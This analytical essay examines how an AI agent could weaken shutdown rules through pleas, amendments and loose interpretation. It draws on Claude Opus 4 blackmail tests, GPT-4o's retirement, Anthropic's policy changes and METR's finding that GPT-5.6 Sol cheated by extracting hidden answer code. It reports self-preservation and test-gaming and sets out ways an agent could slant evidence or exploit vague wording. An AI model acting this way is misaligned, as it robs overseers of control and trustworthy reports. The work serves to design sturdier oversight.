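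Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the engineer's affair in 84% of runs even when the emails indicated that its replacement shared its values, according to eWeek's *New AI Model Threatens Blackmail After Implication It Might Be Replaced*. Most news coverage focused on this blackmail, which occurred in a test where Anthropic had deliberately let the model choose only between blackmailing the engineer and accepting replacement. When the model had more options, it strongly preferred ethical methods such as "emailing pleas to key decisionmakers", as the BBC reports in *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed*.

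The pleas are more relevant to a shutdown rule than the blackmail is. A company can forbid blackmail and recognise it when it happens. An honest email asking the right person to reconsider breaks no obvious rule, and overseers may want to read it. But an agent that sends one has already failed by the standard of the shutdown problem. Anthropic's preference for pleas over threats is reasonable, but it does not weaken the displacement argument.

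These tests are evidence of what one model, Claude Opus 4, did in invented situations, and that model is now old. The decision-makers were also fictional, so the tests couldn't show whether the pleas would have worked. The political experiments show that models can persuade people, and these tests show that a model will sometimes appeal against its replacement. Premise 2 requires such appeals to persuade real overseers.

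### Evidence and drafts

Overseers will see more documents like the slanted summary of the supplier break-in as AI systems take over more of the work of assessing AI systems.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its plan for managing catastrophic risks, warns that models used extensively inside AI companies could have the opportunity to manipulate the evidence people use to judge the models' safety. The warning is stronger for models that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff, or that had doubled the pace of AI progress. By then, AI systems might do much of the research behind risk assessments and be good at deception and obscuring evidence. Anthropic recommends that anyone analysing threats from AI at that stage consider carefully whether much of the key evidence is suspect.

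Anthropic does not claim that any model has manipulated a risk assessment. But AI systems already help produce research on AI persuasion. Costello and colleagues, for example, disclose that they used Claude to write and check analysis code, check their reported numbers and edit the manuscript. This is not improper, but it means that overseers who read a study of AI persuasion may be relying partly on an AI system's account of the data.

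A trigger such as "confirmed unauthorised access" is especially vulnerable to this kind of influence, because someone has to assemble the evidence that confirms it. Suppose the software agent searches the server logs and reports 12 entries as relevant. A safety officer can check all 12 and find them accurate without learning about a thirteenth that proves the break-in.

Even false statements are hard to spot when there are enough of them. In the 2026 political experiments, the unconstrained AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. If each took five minutes to check, an overseer would need about three hours to check a 14-minute conversation. Participants were not good at noticing errors on their own. Whether they felt a persuader had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of that persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

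Asking the agent questions might make things worse. *Диалоги с ИИ способствуют формированию ложных воспоминаний, внедряя в разговоры дезинформацию* (NEWSru.co.il) describes an experiment in which 180 people read a news article, and some then read an AI summary of it or discussed it with a chatbot. People who talked to a chatbot that mixed false details with true ones had the most false memories of the article and the fewest correct ones. A misleading summary had only a slight effect, which could have been chance. With 36 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, and it tested falsehoods rather than selective truths. Still, an officer would be wise to write down what the original report said before discussing the incident with the agent.

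### Attachment

OpenAI briefly reversed its removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT, mainly because of the model's users. The company had removed it on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Many users protested, and some described the loss as they might describe losing a friend. Within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised plenty of notice if the company ever retired it again.

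In late January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only about 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Users protested again, but this time OpenAI went ahead.

People who liked talking to GPT-4o successfully lobbied for its return, without the model needing to plead for itself. Their lobbying would have worked equally well if the model had been indifferent to its own retirement, so a test for shutdown-avoiding behaviour could miss this kind of influence entirely. A ban on letting a model contact its overseers would not prevent it either.

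The protest affected more than one decision. Bringing GPT-4o back was a little like granting an exception, because it reversed a single retirement. Promising notice of future retirements was more like an amendment, because it changed how OpenAI would handle them. The comparison is loose, since OpenAI was replacing a product rather than responding to a safety trigger, and there was no precommitted rule to change. Keeping paying customers happy is also an ordinary commercial reason to bring a product back. But customers would have the same reason to complain if a company had to stop a popular model for safety reasons.

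User attachment kept GPT-4o available for only about six more months, and few people were using it by the end. It might not be possible to delay a safety shutdown that long.

Overseers can also become attached. A safety officer who has worked with the software agent for a year may rely on it and remember many nights when it fixed something important. The persuasion experiments can't measure the effect of this attachment. Costello and colleagues found that larger changes in belief went with factual argument rather than rapport, but their participants had only just met the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues note that their persuaders were also strangers, and that messages from people one knows can be unusually effective. Facts may matter more than warmth in a short conversation but less after a year of working together.

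### From the public to a panel

Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which an AI system tries to persuade a trained panel to change a safety rule. The case for premise 2 therefore depends on extending findings about members of the public to people with expertise, responsibility and colleagues.

The public results may overstate the effect on overseers. Participants in the political experiments could change a rating without any consequences, while an overseer may have to explain a bad decision to an investigator. Firm convictions also reduce the effect. In the original analysis by Costello and colleagues, people who rated a conspiracy theory as extremely important to their view of the world moved by only about 6 points. An overseer who helped write a safety rule may be similarly committed to it.

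Knowing more about an issue may help people resist AI persuasion, but the evidence is weak. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. These figures only compare AI with human persuaders, so they don't show how far the better-informed people moved overall. Knowing more than most of the public about a government policy also falls far short of expertise.

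There are equally good reasons to think the results understate the effect. Someone discussing immigration or housing already has an opinion and can find other sources. An overseer asking why an agent entered a supplier's server may have no source as good as the agent. Experts also take pride in following the evidence, and models are most persuasive when they supply a lot of it. Trust could matter too. Costello and colleagues found larger effects among people who trusted generative AI more, and people who have chosen to give an agent their passwords probably trust it more than most people do.

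A direct test would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could give panels of experienced safety officers a realistic incident and a shutdown rule, then randomly assign each panel to read a neutral report, an AI system's argument for loosening the rule, or a human colleague's argument for loosening it. The panels would vote immediately and again several weeks later. Comparing the AI with a human colleague would be important for measuring how much the AI adds, because someone who wants the repair finished will often argue for loosening the rule anyway.

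## Amendment: changing the rule itself

The software company's nine-member panel could amend its shutdown rule in four ways. It could raise the threshold, so that the company has to stop the agent only after it breaks into three outside systems in a month. It could replace the measurement, accepting an automatic scan of the logs instead of an investigation by the security team. It could narrow the scope by exempting the servers of suppliers under contract. Or it could soften the required action, so that a confirmed break-in leads to a review within 24 hours while the agent keeps working.

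The panel could also tighten the rule in these four ways. The new wording usually shows whether a change tightens or loosens the rule, but the effect of a new measurement is harder to judge. The trigger is still unauthorised access, and whether the company now finds more or less of it depends on whether the scan misses fewer break-ins than the investigators did.

### What a persuader gains

An attempt at an amendment can avert more shutdowns on average than an attempt at an exception, even if it is less likely to succeed, because an amendment can spare the agent many shutdowns and an exception spares it only one. Suppose, using the invented chances from earlier, that an attempt at an exception succeeds 15% of the time and an attempt at an amendment 5% of the time. If the amendment would cover five of the next ten incidents, one attempt at it averts 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 shutdowns on average, compared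 with 0.15 for one attempt at an exception.

The argument for an amendment need not mention a shutdown either. In a quiet month, the software agent could report that the trigger has caused four false alarms this year, that other companies count only break-ins that do damage, and that the security team is overworked. All of this may be true. A panel member who would distrust the agent if it argued against its own shutdown at midnight may trust its review of false alarms, because it is harder to see who benefits from a more general argument.

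### Anthropic's policy up to 2025

Nobody has a long record of amending a shutdown rule. The closest record is for Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which governs the safeguards Anthropic needs to train and release models rather than when it must shut one down. Anthropic amended the policy eight times in under three years, and the change log in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers every version.

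Version 1.0, from September 2023, made if-then commitments that tied each level of capability to a set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic would pause if it couldn't introduce the safeguards in time.

One of the original thresholds was a model's ability to replicate and adapt autonomously, which roughly means copying itself and continuing to run without human help. Version 2.0, in October 2024, turned this threshold into a checkpoint. Reaching it would lead to more testing and faster preparation of safeguards, but would no longer require the safeguards themselves. Anthropic explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threat, and that it no longer thought these abilities, at the levels it first considered, called for ASL-3.

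Version 2.0 also relaxed requirements that Anthropic had failed to meet. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) lists several ways it fell short of version 1.0. It finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, which the new version extended to six months. In one domain, it had not designed its tests to establish a required sixfold safety margin, which the new version replaced with a more general requirement. Anthropic judged the risk from these lapses minimal. Its reasons are plausible, since the short deadline had led teams to test often rather than well, and nobody could measure the margin with confidence. But someone who wanted to weaken a rule could follow the same steps by missing a requirement, calling the miss harmless and then relaxing the requirement.

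Version 2.1, in March 2025, added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced states develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time Anthropic had models at the current one. Anthropic disclosed this in the change log, but in the summary on its update page it mentioned only the broader commitment that replaced the promise.

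Version 2.2 followed on 14 May 2025 and narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which is meant to stop people from stealing a model. The standard already did not cover theft by highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new version also stopped covering theft by any sophisticated insider or any insider whom a state had compromised. Eight days later, Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the first time.

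Anthropic argued that the weapons threat it was most concerned about was large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model. It said this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak, a way of talking a model past its safeguards, than through theft by one of the few employees capable of it. The argument may well be right, but Anthropic did not say in the log whether it could have met the wider standard that month, so an outsider can't tell whether the amendment corrected a mistake or let the company pass.

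### The end of the pause commitment

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened with a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. Version 3.0 removed that commitment in February 2026.

The commitment was less absolute than it sounded. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that version 1.0 let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. Sixteen months before dropping the commitment, Anthropic broadened this exception considerably in version 2.0, which let it lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protections.

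OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, in April 2025. If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions help, but anyone who wants looser rules can still see from the clause that it could help to claim a rival is less careful. Overseers usually can't look inside the rival's laboratory to check.

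Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the rewrite. Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had passed a threshold, which weakened its case for asking others to act. Governments had moved more slowly on safety than it had hoped. And the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement alone. Anthropic added that it could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose. It also argued in the policy that if careful developers pause while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace.

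Anthropic now promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. One is when it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The other is when every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic has not matched them. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

Version 3.0 also removed a threshold that Anthropic was approaching, leaving only a much higher one. Under the old policy, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, Anthropic had to make a written case that it had dealt with the risks of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the change, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that ruling it out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult. Anthropic had published a report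 on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, and version 3.0 requires a report on the risks of Anthropic's models every three to six months.

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but then warmed to it. They worry that dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies. But they prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise that nobody would keep. They also note that the old policy discouraged Anthropic from declaring that a model had reached a threshold, since that could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Anthropic also kept its existing safeguards.

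Other critics have been harsher. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi relays complaints from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, including the loss of the unilateral commitments. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied with a list of decisions that had disadvantaged the company, including a delay to its Mythos model. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, accused Anthropic of quietly retreating from its commitments, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company*. "Quietly" seems an unfair description of version 3.0, which Anthropic announced and explained at length, but it fits some of the smaller changes better.

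### Redefining one threshold

Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how much can depend on a definition. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) set it at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Readers noticed that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress or the productivity of researchers. Five weeks later, in version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it meant the rate of progress.

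Doubling the rate of progress is harder than doubling the inputs to research, because doubling the inputs doesn't necessarily double the output. It is also a demanding standard in itself. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so the effective scale of models grows by a factor of 9. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, so effective scale would grow by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81.

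In version 3.4, released in July 2026, Anthropic also clarified that the threshold would not be met if AI tools greatly sped up research but something else, such as a shortage of computing power, slowed it enough to keep overall progress steady. Anthropic intends the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, where AI systems speed up their own development, but conceded that this had been difficult to define. The threshold is now met if models can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling of progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation and likely to lead to further acceleration.

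Version 3.4 took effect a week before 15 July. METR, an outside nonprofit that tests AI systems, later assessed Anthropic's models as of that date. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had publicly reported a speed-up factor of less than 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed. One METR researcher, Ajeya Cotra, read the evidence the other way, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

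On 10 November, in a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. This is evidence against the suspicion that the revisions were meant to keep the threshold out of reach. But the required action had also changed. Crossing the threshold now leads to security research, closer monitoring and reports with outside review, and does not by itself require Anthropic to stop anything.

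The table sorts the main changes by direction.

| Version | Less demanding | More demanding |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Autonomy threshold becomes a checkpoint; six months between tests instead of three | New threshold for AI research; new reports on capabilities and safeguards |
| 2.1 (March 2025) | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes |
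| 2.2 (May 2025) | Security standard covers fewer insiders | – |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | No general pause commitment; lower research threshold removed | Regular risk reports; public safety goals; outside review in some cases |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | Research threshold takes the harder-to-reach meaning | – |
| 3.2 (April 2026) | – | Anthropic's oversight trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
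| 3.3 (May 2026) | A model must substitute for rare weapons experts, not just help | Threshold covers weapons about as destructive as COVID-19, not only far worse ones |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Steady overall progress doesn't meet the research threshold; fewer staff see full risk reports | Anthropic must disclose when it removes material from public reports |

Nothing in the change log or Anthropic's explanations suggests that an AI system argued for any of these changes. Competition, cost and better information explain them well enough. But even a careful company that published its reasons changed its thresholds, measurements, scope and required actions, and an AI system that wanted any of those changes could have used the same arguments.

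### Who can approve a change

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, propose changes. The board of directors approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's mission. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect and record the changes.

Anthropic needs the Trust's approval to choose an outside reviewer for a risk report, but only has to consult it about amending the policy itself. The Trust still has indirect power, because it can appoint four of the seven directors. But NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) explains that all seven co-founders, together with a majority of votes among shareholders, could dissolve the Trust. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees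 could use this to override the Trust in a dispute over an important safety decision.

The law mostly requires developers to disclose changes to their own rules. California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. If a developer makes a material change, it must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes a similar duty to publish. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to log how and why they changed their framework and to send the new version to the EU's AI Office within five business days.

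None of these requires a company to get outside approval before loosening its rules. They may even make amendments more attractive, because a developer that must follow its own framework can reduce its legal obligations by rewriting it. They may also fail to cover the relevant document. Anthropic uses a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties, and Calvin complains that it contains no binding provisions on models used inside the company. Still, when a company has to publish its reasons, a persuader needs a justification that can withstand critics' scrutiny.

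### Learning or erosion

Companies should amend their rules when they learn something, but overseers who are gradually giving way to persuasion will also believe they are learning. Four signs can help distinguish learning from giving way: the direction of a change, its timing, who drafted it and where the evidence came from.

The easiest thing to check is whether amendments loosen or tighten the rule. People often start with a strict rule because they don't know much yet, so learning will mostly loosen it, as seems to have happened with Anthropic's autonomy threshold. If the first version were as likely to be too strict as too lax, honest corrections would go both ways, and six loosenings in a row would happen by chance only once in 64 times. It also matters what a company loosens and what it tightens. Since version 2.2, Anthropic has mostly loosened triggers and required actions while tightening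 reporting and review. More reporting helps outsiders notice a danger, but it doesn't replace a duty to act on it.

The reason a rule was loosened can be more informative than the change itself. Anthropic says it will try to avoid lowering its published safety goals merely because it failed to achieve them. Its archive of old goals, *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), lets readers compare a goal's original wording and target date with what happened. If Anthropic had applied the same principle to the policy itself, it would have had to examine the relaxed testing deadline in version 2.0 more closely.

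Loosening a rule just before it would constrain a decision is suspicious. Version 2.2 and the removal of the entry-level researcher threshold both raise this suspicion. But people tend to find a rule's flaws when they first have to apply it, so honest corrections will cluster around the same moments. Frequent amendments also make coincidences inevitable. Between 24 February and 8 July 2026, no day was more than three weeks from a new version of Anthropic's policy, so the week between version 3.4 and the models METR assessed means little. A better test than timing is whether the amendment would change a pending decision. If it would, the overseers can decide that case under the old text and apply the new text afterwards.

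An amendment's direction and timing can't distinguish an AI system's influence from ordinary commercial pressure. Each of Anthropic's co-founders holds a stake worth more than $20 billion, according to NPR, so the company might prefer a looser policy without any persuasion from a model. The drafter's identity is more specific evidence. If the software agent wrote the first draft of an amendment to its own shutdown rule, the panel should know that, even if people edited every sentence. Companies could disclose this as Costello and colleagues disclosed their use of Claude. Anthropic's change log has no such disclosures, so it is unclear whether anyone used Claude to draft the policy. But an agent can also influence a draft without writing any of it, by suggesting the idea to a colleague weeks earlier.

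The source of the evidence may be the most useful sign, because overseers can do something about it. Mint reports that Claude already helps with Anthropic's experiments and data processing, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section called "Claude's review of this risk assessment". A review by the model could catch real mistakes, but it shouldn't count as independent support. METR's work is closer to independent support, since its staff could examine private data and interview Anthropic's researchers, but Anthropic redacted much of the result. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. An outside evaluator who works from a company's data also still depends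 on the people or AI systems that produced it.

Suppose the software company's panel is asked to limit the trigger to break-ins that cause damage. In one case, the security team proposes the change when no incident is under review, after studying three years of break-ins in logs that the suppliers kept. In another, the agent drafts the change in the same wording while the panel is deciding about the agent's own break-in, and supports it with logs that the agent selected. The panel could reasonably adopt the amendment in the first case, but in the second it should at least wait until someone else has collected the evidence.

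## Interpretation: same text, different result

An interpretation can keep an agent running without anyone amending the rule or admitting that its trigger occurred. In the example, the safety officer can decide alone in an afternoon that a forgotten password counts as authorisation, and honestly believe they are only applying the rule.

If the officer reads the rule the same way in every later case, the effect is the same as amending "without authorisation" to "without a working password", even though the panel never voted on the change.

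### Why words leave room

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart calls this feature of general language "open texture" in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). His example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. A car is plainly a vehicle. Roller skates resemble a car in some ways but not others, so someone has to decide whether the resemblance is close enough.

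Hart argues that better drafting can't remove these choices entirely. Lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts, so they haven't decided what they want in cases they didn't imagine. People who ban vehicles to keep a park quiet may never have thought about a child's electric toy car. Until one turns up, they haven't decided how much quiet they would give up for the child's enjoyment. Guides to interpretation help, but they are also written in general words that need interpreting. The software company's panel is in the same position if it wrote "unauthorised access" with stolen passwords in mind and never considered a password that a supplier forgot to cancel.

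Sometimes a rule's words are clear but the result still seems wrong. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) discusses an example from Hart's critic Lon Fuller. A station forbids sleeping to stop homeless people from living there, and a tired passenger nods off while waiting for a late train. The passenger is clearly asleep, so the only dispute is whether to follow the rule's words or its purpose. The US Supreme Court faced such a dispute in 1868 and held that a law against obstructing the mail did not cover an officer who arrested a mail carrier.

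An agent could argue that a login with a working password isn't "unauthorised", or it could concede that the rule's wording covers the login but argue that the panel only meant to stop dangerous agents. The second argument is very close to a request for an exception. But if the officer accepts it as an interpretation, the official record will show that the rule didn't apply, and the people who grant exceptions may never hear about the case.

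Lawyers also distinguish rules from standards. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) says the difference is timing, since lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while a standard gets its content afterwards. "Stop the agent if it logs in to any machine not on this list" is a rule, while "Stop the agent if it becomes too dangerous to run" is a standard. Rules usually take more work to write, and standards take more work to apply. A standard also brings back the problem with discretion, because overseers decide what it means while the agent is running. The company's shutdown rule is mostly a rule in Kaplow's sense, but each vague word in it works like a small standard.

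### The example, word by word

Suppose that on Monday night the agent uses the forgotten password to log in to the supplier's server and copies a file it needs for a repair. The server connects directly to the company's network. The company is running 40 copies of the agent, and only one logged in. Four parts of the rule are open to dispute.

| Wording | Stricter reading and result | Looser reading and result |
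|---|---|---|
| "Confirmed" | The security team has found the login in the logs. The 24 hours start on Tuesday morning. | The team has signed its final report. The 24 hours start three weeks later. |
| "Unauthorised" | The supplier did not give permission. The rule applies. | The agent had no valid password. The rule does not apply. |
| "Outside system" | The company does not own the machine. The rule applies. | The machine is not connected to the company's network. The rule does not apply. |
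| "Stop" | Every copy of the agent must stop. All 40 stop. | The copy that logged in must stop. The other 39 keep running. |

The looser readings are all defensible. Log entries can be wrong, so waiting for a full report avoids stopping the agent by mistake. The supplier did issue the password, engineers may well consider a connected server part of their own system, and 39 of the copies did nothing.

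But these readings have consequences beyond this case. If any valid password counts as authorisation, a stolen password does too. If the clock starts only with the final report, an agent that helps with the investigation can delay its own shutdown by finding more logs for people to check. If only one copy has to stop, the other copies may still have the password.

All 40 copies will stop by Wednesday morning only if the officer takes the stricter reading all four times. If the chance of a strict reading is 80% each time and the four choices are independent, the chance of a full and prompt stop is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. An officer who is strict about one word will probably be strict about the others, which would bring the figure closer to 80%. Even so, someone arguing against a full stop has to win on only one of the four readings to prevent it.

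### When the trigger is a number

The company could try to avoid arguments about words by using a number as the trigger, such as the time horizon that METR measures. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gives a model over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, and calculates the length of task that the model can complete with a 50% success rate. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this length is the time a person would need, not the time the model runs.

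In June 2026, METR (2026) published its attempt to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR got very different results depending on how it scored these attempts. The last column of the table is based on a hypothetical rule that requires shutdown at a time horizon of 40 hours or more.

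| How METR scores cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval | 40-hour trigger met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours | No |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours | Yes |
| As success | Over 270 hours | – | Yes |

The model and the test runs are the same in every row, so whether the model has to be shut down depends only on the scoring method. The rule would also have to specify which figure to compare with the trigger. If it used the top of the confidence interval instead of the best estimate, even METR's usual method would just reach 40 hours. METR does not consider any of these figures robust.

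Scoring cheating as failure makes sense when the aim is to measure ability, since a model that looks up the answer hasn't shown that it can do the work. But under a rule that shuts a model down for scoring too high, cheating would lower the model's score and so make shutdown less likely. A company that borrows a measurement from researchers should check that it still makes sense as a trigger for shutdown.

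METR ultimately relied on other evidence: benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend in AI progress. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. This was reasonable, but overseers who relied on other evidence to apply a shutdown trigger would again be using their discretion. Anthropic had a similar problem with its research threshold but resolved the ambiguity openly by amending the text.

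### Who decides what a rule means

Under Anthropic's policy, the responsible scaling officer's duties include "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". The officer also approves relevant decisions about developing and releasing models. One person can therefore decide that a model has not reached a threshold and then approve the release that this interpretation allows.

The officer is subject to some checks. Staff can report suspected breaches to at least one executive who doesn't work under the officer, and if the complaint is about the officer, the recipients must include a board member. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its judgments were right. The policy requires a public log of amendments but not of interpretations. However, Anthropic's regular risk reports must discuss whether it believes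 it has crossed the relevant thresholds.

It matters who interprets a rule, because readers can differ greatly on what it requires. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) adapted 56 rules from the principles Anthropic published for its Claude models. They had five openly available models judge whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For several, including a rule that responses must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in over 85% of conversations. A rule about preferring human control was among the five that divided the models most.

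These percentages count a single dissenter as disagreement. He and colleagues also used entropy, which measures how evenly the models split. If a share *p* of them judge that a response complies, the entropy is

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

This is 0 when all five agree, about 0.72 when they split four to one, and about 0.97 when they split three to two.

"Unauthorised access" is much more concrete than "humanity's benefit", and the experiment didn't include any human readers, so safety officers might disagree less than the models did. The findings apply more directly to a company that lets an AI monitor apply its shutdown rule. Without instructions on how to read the rules, all five models tended to read them broadly, but the strength of this tendency varied by model and by rule, so the company's choice of monitor would partly determine how its rule is interpreted. A broad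 reading can make the rule stricter or more lenient, depending on which word is read broadly. Reading "access" broadly makes the rule cover more logins, but reading "authorisation" broadly makes it cover fewer.

### Limiting the choice of readings

He and colleagues tested two ways a company could reduce disagreement. One was to tell the models how to read a rule, such as narrowly or according to its purpose. On the five most disputed rules, disagreement was the highest, or nearly the highest, when the models got no such instructions. But many kinds of instruction reduced disagreement on some rules, while only a few did on others.

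The other was to reword the rules. One model read each rule in 12 different ways, and the researchers looked for wordings that made the 12 verdicts agree. For five highly disputed rules, average entropy had ranged from 0.27 to 0.41 and fell below 0.1. Most of the seven people who reviewed the new wordings saw no substantial change in meaning. But two versions of one rule differed in whether a response had to oppose torture or only avoid promoting it. A rule that demands less can be easier to agree on, and He and colleagues acknowledge that consistent judgments may not match what the rule's authors intended.

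The software company could apply both ideas by **fixing the measuring method in advance**. It could specify that the 24 hours start when anyone on the security team finds the login in either company's logs. If it used a time horizon, it could count cheating as success and compare the top of the confidence interval with the trigger. It should make these choices before anyone knows which would keep the agent running. But fixed methods go out of date. In 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance, partly because they could miss new risks or be too strict, and partly because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. The software company could update its method between assessments, but not during one.

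The company could also adopt **a default reading in favour of shutdown**: when two readings are reasonable, the stricter one applies. The agent would then have to show that the strict reading is unreasonable, which is harder than suggesting a plausible alternative. American courts sometimes resolve doubt the other way, striking down vague criminal laws that give people too little guidance. But a shutdown isn't a punishment, so the company has less reason to give the agent the benefit of the doubt.

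Anthropic uses a similar default when deciding whether a risk report is "significantly redacted", one of two conditions that together make outside review compulsory. A report counts as significantly redacted if the officer, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust judges that it is. Persuading three of them otherwise doesn't change the result if the fourth disagrees. The drawback is that a shutdown rule with such a default will sometimes stop a harmless agent.

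**An interpreter without a stake in the system** would have less reason to prefer the looser reading. Anthropic's rules for choosing outside reviewers are a useful model, and an employee of the software company could hardly meet them. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and their superiors can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also can't have close personal relationships with anyone there. Reviewers should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue and reputation.

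A formally independent evaluator may still not be fully independent. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR understood that the team was checking only for confidential information, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on private information. An interpreter with no stake in the outcome can also be persuaded by a good argument, as participants in the political experiments were.

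Publishing rulings would make it easier to notice when interpretations drift. Suppose the officer first accepts as "authorised" a password that the supplier forgot to cancel. A later ruling accepts one that the supplier issued to another contractor, the next accepts one that somebody left in public code, and the last accepts one that the agent guessed. Each case resembles the one before, but anyone who reads all four rulings can see how much the meaning of "authorised" has changed.

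Courts generally follow their earlier rulings, which makes their decisions more predictable, but a company that did the same could have to keep repeating a mistake. It could instead make only strict rulings binding and require the officer to justify leniency in each new case. Publishing rulings shows the agent which arguments have worked, but that seems acceptable if nobody outside the company could check the rulings otherwise.

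Finally, **the system under review should not draft the interpretation**. The officer may need the agent to explain what it did on the server, but not what "unauthorised" means. The officer could write down an interpretation before reading the agent's account, and make sure no other copy of the agent helps to draft it. Even an account of the facts can favour one interpretation. For example, "logged in with valid credentials" and "used a password that the supplier had forgotten to cancel" describe the same event. It would be safer for someone on the security team to summarise the facts for the officer.

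### Backing a precise trigger with a broad one

Precise rules leave less to argue about, but they can give the wrong result. Hart warns that fixing a word's meaning too rigidly settles future cases "in the dark". A shutdown rule with a fixed list of permitted machines would stop an agent that logged in to a harmless machine not on the list, and would miss a dangerous act that involved no login.

Precise rules also encourage gaming. An agent that knows which servers it is forbidden to access could ask an employee to log in to one and fetch a file. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating is some evidence that a model can find ways to pass a test without doing what the test is meant to check.

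One partial solution is to choose triggers that people will rarely regret following. Hart observes that precise rules work best when one fact nearly always outweighs the rest. His example is killing, which we can forbid in general because few circumstances excuse it and we can list most of them in advance. An agent disabling its own monitor is therefore a better precise trigger than an agent making an unusual login.

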